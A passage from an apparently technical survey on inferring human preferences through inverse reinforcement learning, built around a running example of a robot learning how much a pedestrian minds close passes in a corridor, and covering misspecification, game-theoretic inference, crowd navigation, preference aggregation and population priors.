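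They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation could supply. The Boltzmann rule already includes one, that β is positive. Observation cannot confirm this because a negative β combined with the reverse of Ana's reward function predicts exactly the same percentages.

Their poker example shows what else might help. A player calls with a very strong hand. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If she were a program, an engineer could read the code to see whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. With a human player, people would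 watch how she plays other hands, but they would also rely on the many assumptions they already make about how people think.

### What the theorem implies for a robot in a corridor

The theorem shows that some assumptions are necessary, but it doesn't show that they have to be strong. Suppose designers assume that Ana loses one point per second and c points per close pass, and that she takes the option she prefers more often than not. The first assumption excludes all four strange accounts. If she goes wide in 80% of meetings when the detour adds 2 seconds and in 35% when it adds 4, the second assumption implies that c is between 2 and 4. This range holds for any positive β, even one that varies from place to place.

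Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. They take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. A robot's designers can build in the same assumptions. The half-maximal regret is also a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including many that nobody would attribute to a pedestrian.

The theorem matters more when someone proposes replacing the designers' assumptions with more data or a more powerful learning system. In practice, the weak point is the assumption that people's choices usually serve their own preferences, because some errors bias most of a person's choices in the same direction.

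### Systematic errors

One cause is false belief. In a discussion of wrong assumptions in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A robot that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted something else, perhaps a walk. If Ana's limit is 5 seconds but she thinks a 3-second detour takes 6, she will pass closely every time, and the robot will wrongly conclude that c is below 3.

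Some movements may not be choices. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked has revealed anything about his values. Similarly, a robot that records every sidestep as a decision may mistake a reflex for a preference when a person jumps out of the way of a door.

People also give too much weight to what is immediate. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she planned perfectly apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, that probability returned roughly to its starting value, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to put off unpleasant things that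 are close at hand, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

How far ahead people look may also vary from moment to moment. Earlier experiments found that time pressure can make people plan fewer steps ahead, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of variation to IRL. Its method learns one reward function and several policies that look different numbers of steps ahead, then estimates which policies the player is using in each situation. It was tested on recordings of 52 people playing a street-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. In new street-crossing episodes it predicted 64.7% of actions, against 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. However, the two methods learned broadly consistent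 reward functions, so the better predictions don't show that the new method learned the players' preferences more accurately.

Attitudes to risk create a similar confusion. Most choice models assume that people weigh each outcome by its probability, but people tend to give rare disasters more weight than that. In one standard formula, a 1% chance can count as much as an 8% chance should. Suppose Ana would accept 1 second of delay to avoid closeness itself and 50 seconds to avoid being bumped, and a close pass carries a 1% risk of a bump. If she weighs the bump by its actual probability, c is 1.5. If she treats the 1% as 8%, she will behave as if c were 5. A robot that assumes she uses the actual probability may attribute the difference to a strong dislike of closeness. Then, even when it can pass her with no risk of a bump, it will make her wait up to 4.5 seconds when she would accept only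 1.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of learner in simulated corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. Both tried to recover artificial users' reward functions from their choices between robot actions with uncertain outcomes. One assumed that users judge an action by the average reward of its possible outcomes, while the other allowed for users who overweight rare events and mind losses more than they value gains. When users had these attitudes, the first learner kept making more serious mistakes, while the second improved with more data. When users did average, the first learner did best because the second's extra parameters slowed learning. The study did not include human users.

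Finally, the person may have had fewer options than the robot thinks. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, and who can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. A robot that thinks they could have kept the cup upright will conclude that they wanted to spill it. In an idealised case with a perfectly rational teacher, they proved that a robot that overestimates a person's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward function. A robot that underestimates those abilities can, at worst, learn nothing. They therefore favour underestimating, and have the robot compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones. In simulations and a user study, this method inferred what people meant more accurately than the alternatives they tested.

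The same caution applies in a corridor. If Ana is carrying a stack of boxes, she may be unable to sidestep quickly enough for a wide pass. A robot that includes that meeting in its estimate may wrongly infer that she doesn't mind close passes, while leaving it out loses only one observation.

### Which wrong models do harm

No choice model will be exactly right, so designers need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the standard models, again assuming the robot knows the person's policy perfectly.

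If a person follows the Boltzmann rule, a robot that assumes the wrong β will still rank all policies correctly in the environment where it watched. Suppose Ana's β is 1 and her limit is 3.4, but the robot assumes a β of 2. If it can also estimate her penalty for each second, it will arrive at 0.5 points per second and 1.7 per close pass, and the ratio is still 3.4. If the designers instead fix the penalty for a second at one point, no value of c will fit both the 80% and the 35%, so they can tell that something is wrong. Skalse and Abate's result covers a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, so it doesn't apply when β differs between the office and the stairs.

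If the robot only needs the best policy for that environment, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The person's percentages can depart from the formula in any way, as long as every action has some chance and the best action is always the most likely one. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no departure. Skalse and Abate (2023) summarize their earlier results in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* and place a third model, *maximum causal entropy*, between the two. It extends Ziebart's method to settings where actions have uncertain results.

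All three models are vulnerable to mistakes about how much a person discounts later rewards, or about the probabilities of what happens after each action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike. Even an arbitrarily small mistake of either kind can produce an error of about 0.5 or more. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, arbitrarily small inaccuracies in the observed policy can bring the error close to 1.

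These results are less serious for Ana than they sound. Someone who goes wide 50.1% of the time and someone who does so 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Confusing them is a maximal error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which doesn't measure how strongly people feel, yet neither person would lose much from the robot's mistake. The results about discounting and chance also rely on strange reward functions like the shaped ones in the last section. Designers can exclude those by leaving only c unknown. Then, if the robot assumes no discounting when Ana discounts by 1% per second, it puts the penalty for a 2-second detour at 2 instead of 1.99. However, this restriction may also exclude her real preferences.

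Experiments suggest that better models help. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that built many known human biases into inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Inaccurate models of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

Another approach is to limit how large a person's errors can be without modelling how they arise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward function, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. The robot keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Suppose Ana's choices at each of the two spots fall short of the best choice by at most half a point per meeting on average. If c were above 4.5, her 20% of close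 passes at the 2-second spot would put her over that limit. If c were below about 2.6, her 35% of wide passes at the 4-second spot would do so. So c lies between about 2.6 and 4.5.

New demonstrators can only shrink the set. If they are varied enough, it can narrow to reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The paper also constructs cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods retain a fixed error while this method can make its error as small as desired. But if a stated limit is too small, the robot may discard the correct reward function. For example, if Ana's real limit is 2, her wide passes at 4 seconds lose her 0.7 points per meeting, so a stated limit of half a point excludes the correct reward function. Combining demonstrations from different people is also risky in a corridor, because their values of c may differ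 greatly.

### People who are still learning what they like

Ana may be new to the building. She doesn't yet know how long the detours take or how much a close pass will bother her, so she tries both. Her preferences may stay the same while she finds out what they are.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a broad class of people who are still learning which actions are best, called *no-regret learners*. Their average loss per choice, compared with taking the best action all along, shrinks toward zero over time. The paper doesn't assume that they learn in any particular way. To find the best action for such a person, a robot can simply assume it is whatever the person last did in the same situation. The robot's total loss is then at most the person's own total loss plus a small fixed amount for each situation.

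But the robot can't learn how strong the preference is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of estimating rewards, there is a no-regret learner for whom the robot's estimate stays wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink. If Ana settles on going wide at 2 seconds, her c could be 2.1 or 20, so the robot knows what to do at 2 seconds but not at 3.

A second kind of learner, who eventually follows the Boltzmann rule, reveals more. These people never stop making mistakes, and the frequency of their mistakes shows how strong their preferences are. If the robot knows β, it can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by counting how often the person takes each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a robot can also match these learners' settled behaviour with a total error that grows only slowly.

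Watching a person learn can reveal their preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana with equal chance. Someone who knows the odds has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. But someone who doesn't know the odds will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other.

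A robot that assumes a learner is already experienced can waste most of the evidence. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, a robot that made this mistake gave the true one a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. A robot with a roughly correct model of learning often did much better, reaching at least 20% across a wide range of incorrect settings for that model. Giles and Chan think their results support the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. For Ana, this would mean ignoring her first weeks in the building.

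### What uncertain decisions reveal

The best evidence that behaviour can reveal exact preferences comes from *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021). It considers yes-or-no decisions in which the person doesn't know the right answer, a setting that looks harder than the corridor. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared, so releasing that traveller reveals nothing about the person's preferences. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the person weighs a needless quarantine against a missed infection.

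Suppose Ana sees someone far down the corridor who may turn into an office before reaching her. Stepping aside now takes 2 seconds. If she keeps going, she loses c points when the other person keeps coming and nothing when they turn off. Let q be the probability that they keep coming. Stepping aside is better when q × c is greater than 2, which means when q exceeds 2/c. If she starts stepping aside when q reaches 50%, her c is 4. The robot can learn this from 2-second detours alone. When she was certain that someone was coming, the robot could learn from the same detour only that c was above 2.

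Laidlaw and Russell calculated that log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to find the person's threshold to within ε, with a chance δ of failure. Here p measures how often the person faces cases near their threshold. If all probabilities are equally common, p is 1, and 74 decisions locate Ana's threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. That puts c between about 3.6 and 4.4. If there is no uncertainty, p is zero, and no number of decisions is enough.

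The method even works for some people who choose badly. Ana may judge only by how fast the other person is walking and ignore where they are looking. If the robot knows which evidence she ignores, the same formula applies with adjusted probabilities. If it has to work that out too, the number of decisions it needs to observe grows with the square of the precision. It also requires, in effect, that no other way of choosing badly produces choices too similar to hers at a different threshold.

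This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume a lot about the planner. The person must apply one threshold consistently and minimise average loss, at least among the rules they consider. Random slips like those in the Boltzmann rule break the first requirement, and overweighting rare events breaks the second. The robot must also know how likely each outcome is given what the person sees. In a corridor, that means knowing how often people who look and walk a certain way turn into an office. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the robot knows only that the person's losses are close to the minimum, the threshold remains uncertain even with unlimited data.

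### How to choose a model

The decision that the robot faces should determine how much the designers assume. For a 2-second detour, all three values of β in the table lead to a wide pass, so there is no reason to argue about them. At 3 seconds, a β of 2 leads to a close pass and the other two lead to a wide one. This is how the main options compare if Ana goes wide in 80% of meetings at 2 seconds and 35% at 4:

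| Assumption | What the robot concludes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what she prefers | Nothing, because no c fits her mixed choices | A single slip can exclude the truth |
| She does what she prefers more often than not | c is between 2 and 4 | Most of her choices may be wrong in the same direction |
| Her errors cost at most half a point per meeting at each spot | c is between 2.6 and 4.5 | The limit may be too small |
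| She follows the Boltzmann rule with one β | c is about 3.4 | β may vary, making the robot confident and wrong |
| She has a particular bias, such as overweighting rare events | Depends on the bias | It may be the wrong bias, and learning takes more data |

The narrower conclusions depend on stronger assumptions, and more recordings from the same two spots do little to test those assumptions. Accurate prediction isn't a reliable test either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, while a model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately.

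It is better to measure a person's reliability where their preference is hardly in doubt. When the corridor is empty, Ana presumably wants the quicker route around a pillar. If she takes a route that is 1 second longer 27% of the time, her β is about 1, and the robot learns this without assuming anything about close passes. It still has to assume that she chooses just as reliably when someone is coming toward her.

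## Separating a person's preferences from their reactions to others

When someone comes toward Ana, her choice of path depends partly on that person. If she takes the wide path, she may want the space, be acting politely, be following a rule of the building, or have judged that the other person wasn't going to move. A robot that only sees her step aside can't tell which reason applies, even though the reasons call for different ways of passing her.

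### The same step for different reasons

Suppose a wide pass takes 2 extra seconds, and the robot is considering two accounts of how Ana passes people. In the *space account*, she dislikes close passes and goes wide 80% of the time, whoever is coming. In the *courtesy account*, she hardly minds close passes but gives way to people who won't give way to her, so she goes wide 80% of the time when the other person won't yield and 20% of the time when they would.

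The robot starts with even odds between the two accounts. Each time Ana chooses, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probability of her choice under one account to its probability under the other.

| The other person | Ana's choice | Space account | Courtesy account | Odds on the space account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won't yield | Wide | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |
| Won't yield | Close | 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 |
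| Would yield | Wide | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Would yield | Close | 20% | 80% | 1 to 4 |

Watching Ana meet a thousand people who won't yield doesn't change the robot's odds on whether she wants space or is only being courteous. If she passes widely twice around people who would yield, the odds that she wants space rise to 16 to 1. The robot needs to know which explanation is right because it can yield too. If Ana wants space, it should pass her widely, even though she has to wait 2 seconds. If she was only being courteous, it should pass her closely and save her the time.

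The robot often can't see whether the other person would have yielded, because once Ana has stepped aside they don't have to. It has to guess from how they move or how they behaved at other meetings. In a similar task, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, classified real pedestrians by whether they reacted to a robot, with an average accuracy of 73% across the two groups. Suppose Ana's robot is equally accurate with both groups, and half the people in the corridor yield. When it classifies someone as a yielder, it is wrong 27% of the time, so the courtesy account predicts wide passes in 36% of those meetings instead of 20%. One wide pass then moves the odds to only 2.2 to 1. If the robot doesn't try to distinguish yielders, the same pass moves the odds to 1.6 to 1.

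### Rules of the place

People in a corridor may follow norms such as keeping to the right or giving way to anyone with a heavy load. Guo, Wang and colleagues treat such norms as separate causes of behaviour in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*. Their method models a person as having one reward function for the task and another for each norm, and the context determines how much each one counts. For example, a privacy norm applies when a household robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen. The method uses demonstrations to learn both the reward functions and the conditions that activate them. Because each norm has its own reward function, computation grows in proportion to the number of norms, and the robot doesn't have to treat every combination of circumstances as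 a new problem.

Suppose a sign outside a clinic asks people to keep well apart. If Ana takes a detour around people 80% of the time there and 30% of the time elsewhere in the building, for detours of the same length, the robot can attribute much of the difference to the sign. If the same rule applies everywhere she walks, the robot has no such comparison and can't tell whether she is following the rule or her own preference.

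Guo and colleagues also assume that the demonstrators comply with the norms. But Ana may be ignoring the sign and going wide outside the clinic because the clinic is full of coughing people. This hardly matters near the clinic, since the robot should follow the rule there too. It causes an error when the robot applies what it learned there to a corridor without a sign.

### Forecasts of what the other person will do

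Researchers model people who adjust to each other using game theory, the study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) describes the approach in robotics, where each person or robot has an objective and the model looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In an *inverse game*, the observer starts from people's behaviour and looks for objectives that would make that behaviour an equilibrium.

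Suppose Ana meets her colleague Ben. Each can step aside, which takes 2 seconds, or keep going. If both keep going, they pass closely, and Ana loses c points and Ben loses b points.

| What happens | When this is an equilibrium | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana steps aside, Ben keeps going | c is above 2 | Nothing about Ben |
| Ana keeps going, Ben steps aside | b is above 2 | Nothing about Ana |
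| Both keep going | c and b are below 2 | Both limits are low |
| Both step aside | Never | The model doesn't fit |

In the earlier sections, if Ana walked straight on when a detour would have taken 2 seconds, that was evidence that c was below 2. That inference fails when Ben steps aside, because Ana may want space but expect him to yield, so she can get it without taking the detour. The space account above doesn't cover this case, because under it she goes wide whoever is coming.

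When both limits are above 2, there is another equilibrium in which each person varies their choice at random. Ben is willing to do this only if he expects to lose the same number of points either way. He loses 2 points if he steps aside, and b points, his limit, if he and Ana both keep going, so she must keep going with probability 2/b. If she steps aside 80% of the time, b is 10. This result doesn't depend on her own limit, as long as it is above 2. If the same 80% is instead interpreted as noisy choices, as in the last section, a β of 1 gives an estimate of 3.4 for her limit. How often Ana steps aside is therefore evidence about her limit or about Ben's, depending on the model.

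All this assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's limits. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) points out that existing methods generally make this assumption, even though the observer doesn't know the limits. In the paper's example, one driver wants to move into another's lane. Each is mistaken about which lane the other wants, so both drive overcautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that each driver knows what the other wants may conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

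The same thing can happen in the corridor. If Ana and Ben both have limits of 5 and each expects the other to step aside, they will pass closely, and a standard inverse game will put both limits below 2. Khan and colleagues' method estimates both what each person wants and what each thinks the others want. In simulated games and a simulated lane change, it found misunderstandings that standard inference missed. However, if everyone has a single limit, it must estimate four numbers instead of two for two people, and 100 instead of ten for ten people. Some of these numbers can't be learned at all. If Ana would act the same way whatever she believed about Ben, her behaviour contains no information about that belief.

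### How people behave around the robot

When the robot, rather than another person, is coming toward Ana, it influences the behaviour it is trying to learn from. Early navigation software mostly ignored this influence, with poor results. In 2010 Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot forecasts each pedestrian's path separately and avoids everywhere they might be. In a dense crowd this rules out every path, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

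Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path, so better forecasts of each individual aren't enough. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, although they would make one if the robot approached. Trautman therefore forecast the paths of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that they make room for each other. He tested several methods in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his best cooperative method did about as well as a robot under human remote control. A method that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

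*HiCrowd* (2026) reported 20 trials in a crowded science museum with no collisions or freezing. A supervisor held a handle on the robot whenever it was driving itself, so visitors may have reacted differently than they would to a robot alone.

A robot that counts on cooperation can collide with people who don't cooperate. Santjoko and colleagues measured how often different methods got a robot through simulated crowds of 20 people:

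| Method | Success when people react to the robot | Success when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Trained among people who react | 99.2% | 59.5% |
| Planner based on a Nash equilibrium | 86.8% | 23.0% |
| Trained among people who don't react | 100% | 97.2% |
| Adjusts to whether nearby people seem to react | 99.3% | 95.5% |

The robot trained among people who don't react was the safest, but its path through a cooperative crowd averaged 16.2 metres, compared with 11.0 for the robot that adjusts. Santjoko and colleagues note that an unexpected movement isn't necessarily a sign of danger, since the pedestrian may be making room. In simulation, their classifier was correct about 85% of the time, but 77% when people switched between reacting and not reacting. They haven't yet used it to steer a physical robot. In their demonstrations with real people, they told the robot in advance who would yield.

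These systems predict whether someone will yield, not whether they mind yielding. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that classifies pedestrians as cooperative or uncooperative and can pass closer to the cooperative ones. They report half as many collisions as existing methods. But a pedestrian who steps aside because she dislikes close passes could be classified as cooperative, and the robot could then pass her more closely than it passes someone who doesn't care.

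Reactions also depend on the type of robot. Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *PeRoI*, filmed pedestrians at two outdoor sites with no robot, a stationary robot or a moving one. Depending on the robot, 26 to 34% of people avoided it and 2 to 8% were drawn toward it. People avoided an industrial base on wheels most often and were most often drawn toward a four-legged robot. Only 260 of the 18,669 recorded paths came from sessions with a moving robot, which a person was steering. The researchers labelled the reactions by hand, and "avoidance" means only that someone changed course to keep their distance, whether out of dislike, caution or politeness.

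These figures cast doubt on the assumption that Ana minds a close pass by a robot exactly as much as one by a person. Reactions to a robot also do not always reflect a preference about delay or distance. Someone who steps in front of a robot to test whether it will stop may be happy to let it pass closely a minute later.

The robot's own behavior affects how much it can learn. If it never yields, none of its meetings with Ana can distinguish the space account from the courtesy account. If it always stops early and leaves her plenty of room, it never sees her choose. In the simple example, it learns most by being visibly ready to yield and giving her time to decide. Over months, the robot's behavior may also change what she prefers.

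Simulated training often leaves out differences in how people react to a robot. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that many training environments generate pedestrians' paths independently of the robot or have every pedestrian respond to it in one fixed way.

### Watching how people treat each other

A robot can reduce its influence by watching people interact with one another before it meets them. In *PRISM*, Chen, Taketsugu and Ukita (2026) tested this approach with simulated pedestrians, each of whom had a trait between 0 and 1. Pedestrians at 0 looked 2 seconds ahead, noticed others within 2 metres and kept no extra distance. Those at 1 looked 10 seconds ahead, noticed others within 10 metres and kept an extra 0.15 metres, so they gave way early.

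A neural network converted the last three seconds of each pedestrian's movement, along with the movements of the robot and other people nearby, into a list of numbers describing the pedestrian's style. The researchers trained it on 100,000 frames for which they knew the pedestrians' true traits. They trained it to estimate the trait, reconstruct the pedestrian's path, and produce similar descriptions for pedestrians with similar traits.

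The network's estimates of the trait had an average error of 0.203, only modestly better than guessing. If traits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25. Versions of the network that weren't trained to estimate the trait had average errors of 0.247 or 0.248.

The effect on navigation was larger. In 500 test runs per method, the robot's collision rate fell from 19% to 12% with the style descriptions, and its success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Collisions also fell by 2 to 6 percentage points in four other settings with more or fewer people or obstacles. The margin of error from chance differences between runs is about 4.5 points either way, so the 7-point drop is probably real for these two trained robots. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the training, which could have produced different figures.

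There was also no test of a robot that knew the pedestrians' true traits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing who tends to yield. The robot receives nine extra numbers for each pedestrian, and these may contain other useful information about how people are moving. Its collisions with obstacles also fell, from 6% to 4%. One of the nine numbers is a confidence score, but it measures only how steady the estimate has been, so a consistently wrong estimate gets a high score.

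The simulation gave the network every pedestrian's exact position, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Real pedestrians also don't have known traits that a network could train on. Even a perfect estimate of the trait wouldn't determine Ana's c, because the trait describes how readily she gives way, not why. PRISM at least avoids the problem with Shi and colleagues' rule, because its robot incurs the same penalty for getting too close to people of any style.

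### Whether people want robots to act as they do

Even if the robot learns how much delay Ana accepts for her own sake, she may want it to behave differently from her. The best evidence on this comes from studies of automated cars.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode in a simulated automated car that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. In each of the four driving tasks, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was most like theirs, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student complained that a car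 left more room than they would have, although it was replaying that student's own driving.

When the researchers looked at the tasks separately, the students' preference for more cautious driving than their own was significant in only two. In another, their own driving was on average more defensive than the style they preferred. The four styles they could choose from also may not have included the one they really wanted.

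Later studies mostly agree that people want a more cautious car. Most of the 352 people in a survey reported by Insurance Journal (2021) wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic simulator that moved with the car, and 32 people completed the study. Participants found a gentle style that moved away from oncoming traffic more trustworthy and comfortable than a replay of their own driving. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving. But Haselberger and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict, with some finding that people preferred their own style.

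In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke avoided the problem of limited options by letting 14 people adjust the automated car themselves. The driving styles people chose often differed from their own, with the automated car going more slowly, accelerating more smoothly and leaving larger gaps than they did.

The telepresence robot is most like these cars because it acts on Ana's behalf while she isn't fully in control. If she accepts delays of up to 3.4 seconds when walking but wants the robot to accept up to 5, a robot that copies her will pass people too closely whenever a wide pass would delay it by 4 seconds. The driving evidence applies less directly to a robot that walks toward her, since she is neither driver nor passenger. In both cases, more recordings of how she walks can't show how she wants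 the robot to move differently. Basu and colleagues conclude that people can demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven, so a car needs other kinds of guidance from them.

### Comparing Ana's delay with Ben's

When a robot has to choose between people, it needs to know how strong their preferences are relative to each other, as well as what each person wants. Suppose the robot is blocking a narrow part of the corridor and must delay either Ana by 3 seconds or Ben by 7. It should delay Ana if a second matters equally to both, but Ben if a second matters three times as much to Ana. The robot can't learn this ratio from either person's behaviour, because choices don't reveal the scale of a reward function.

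A robot can't tell how much people care about something from how often they make mistakes, because under the Boltzmann rule someone who cares twice as much behaves exactly like someone who is twice as reliable. If the robot assumes that Ana and Ben are equally reliable (have the same β), and Ben is less consistent because he looks at his phone, it will conclude that his time matters less.

Putting everyone on a standard scale doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose Ana's limit is 3 seconds of delay to avoid a close pass and Ben's is 9, and designers scale each person's weights on delay and close passes to add up to 1, as a version of Abbeel and Ng's convention would. Each second of delay then counts as 1/4 of a point for Ana and 1/10 for Ben. If the robot must delay Ana by three seconds (0.75 points) or Ben by seven (0.7 points), it delays Ben, whose time counts for less only because he minds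 close passes more.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended Russell's assistance game to several people. The robot tries to maximise the total of everyone's rewards. In one version, the robot chooses among a fixed set of options, and the researchers put people's rewards on a common scale by assuming that each person's rewards for all the options add up to the same amount. Someone who cares about a single option then has more influence over it than someone who likes several. The robot could instead try to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off, but that rule also needs a common scale. Designers can defend any of these choices as fair, but they can't determine from recordings which one to use.

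### Reasons to exaggerate

When a robot combines several people's wishes, those people may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose the robot applies one limit to everyone, the average of the limits it infers from Ana and Ben. Ana wants the limit to be 6 and Ben wants it to be 2. If both behave naturally, the robot uses 4. If Ana behaves as though her limit were 10, the average becomes 6, which is what she wants. Ben can respond by never going wide, as though his limit were zero, but then Ana can behave as though hers were 12. Ana gets the limit she wants because Ben can't go below zero, while she has room to exaggerate further.

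Theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard show that a cleverer way of combining people's wishes won't generally solve this. A rule is *straightforward* if everyone has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard proved in 1973 that, if people can have any preferences and chance plays no part, a straightforward rule must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. In 1978 he proved that a straightforward rule involving chance must be a random mixture of rules that each either allow only two outcomes or put one person in control. In a follow-up to the first paper on these games, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) applied the 1978 theorem to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations.

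They also showed that when the robot matches everyone's combined feature averages, a person can quickly compute the misleading demonstration that benefits them most. This requires knowing what the others demonstrated, and few pedestrians are likely to attempt it. But cruder exaggeration needs no calculation. If Ben notices that the robot always gives way to people who walk straight at it, he has a reason to do the same. Fickinger and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours.

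People lose more by exaggerating their preferences in a corridor than on Twitter. To make her limit look like 10, Ana has to take 8-second detours when she would accept only 6, and she loses 2 points each time. Fickinger and colleagues proved that if people care enough about the direct consequences of their demonstrations, compared with what the robot does afterwards, they do best by acting honestly under any rule. Weaker consequences can also reduce manipulation. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of the possible preferences allowed manipulation when voting had no direct consequences, but only a ninth did when those consequences mattered as much as the result.

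Whether pretending is worth the effort depends on how long people demonstrate and how long the robot then acts on what it learned. If Ana knows that one afternoon of recordings will determine how the robot behaves for years, a few unnecessary detours may be worth it to her. She has much less reason to pretend if the robot learns from months of her ordinary walks to the office, because she would have to take those detours every day.

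## Learning about one person from few observations

A robot can watch Ana walk to her office for months, but it may meet a visitor or a temporary colleague only a dozen times. With so few observations, designers have to decide how much the robot should rely on what it knows about other people. They can use one model for everyone, one for each group of similar people, or one for each person.

The Google Maps system mentioned earlier learned from 110 million trips, using a model shared across drivers. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) measures route quality by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took, and the system's 16 to 24% gain is an increase in that share. For cars worldwide, it rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned method to 49.6%. The system learns a separate reward function for each region but uses the same one for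 every driver in that region. These functions did worse when the researchers tried them in other regions.

With so many trips, the system could learn about individual stretches of road. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the system learned a large reward for driving through it. A dozen meetings with Ana are too few to learn anything so detailed, but they may be enough to estimate one number, c, if the robot starts from a sensible guess.

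### Starting from what other people want

Even if the robot has a separate model for Ana, watching other people helps because it shows which limits are common. Suppose limits across the building have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of people have a limit between 2 and 4 seconds. The robot can use this distribution as a *population prior*, its starting belief about anyone it hasn't met. Suppose also that each pass gives the robot a reading of Ana's limit with a typical error of 2 seconds.

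In reality the robot sees only whether she goes wide. Under the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, one such choice carries about as much information as a reading with an error of 2 seconds if the detour is close to her limit. If the detour is so short that she would take it 95% of the time, the equivalent error rises to 4.6 seconds.

Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the prior, σ the error of one reading, and x̄ the average of n readings. If limits and errors both follow bell curves, then

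estimate = (σ²m + ns²x̄) / (σ² + ns²)

uncertainty = sσ / √(σ² + ns²)

With the numbers above, these become (12 + nx̄)/(4 + n) and 2/√(4 + n). The prior has the same weight as four passes. If Ana's first 4 readings average 5 seconds, the estimate is 4, halfway between her readings and the population mean. If the average is still 5 after 12 passes, the estimate is 4.5.

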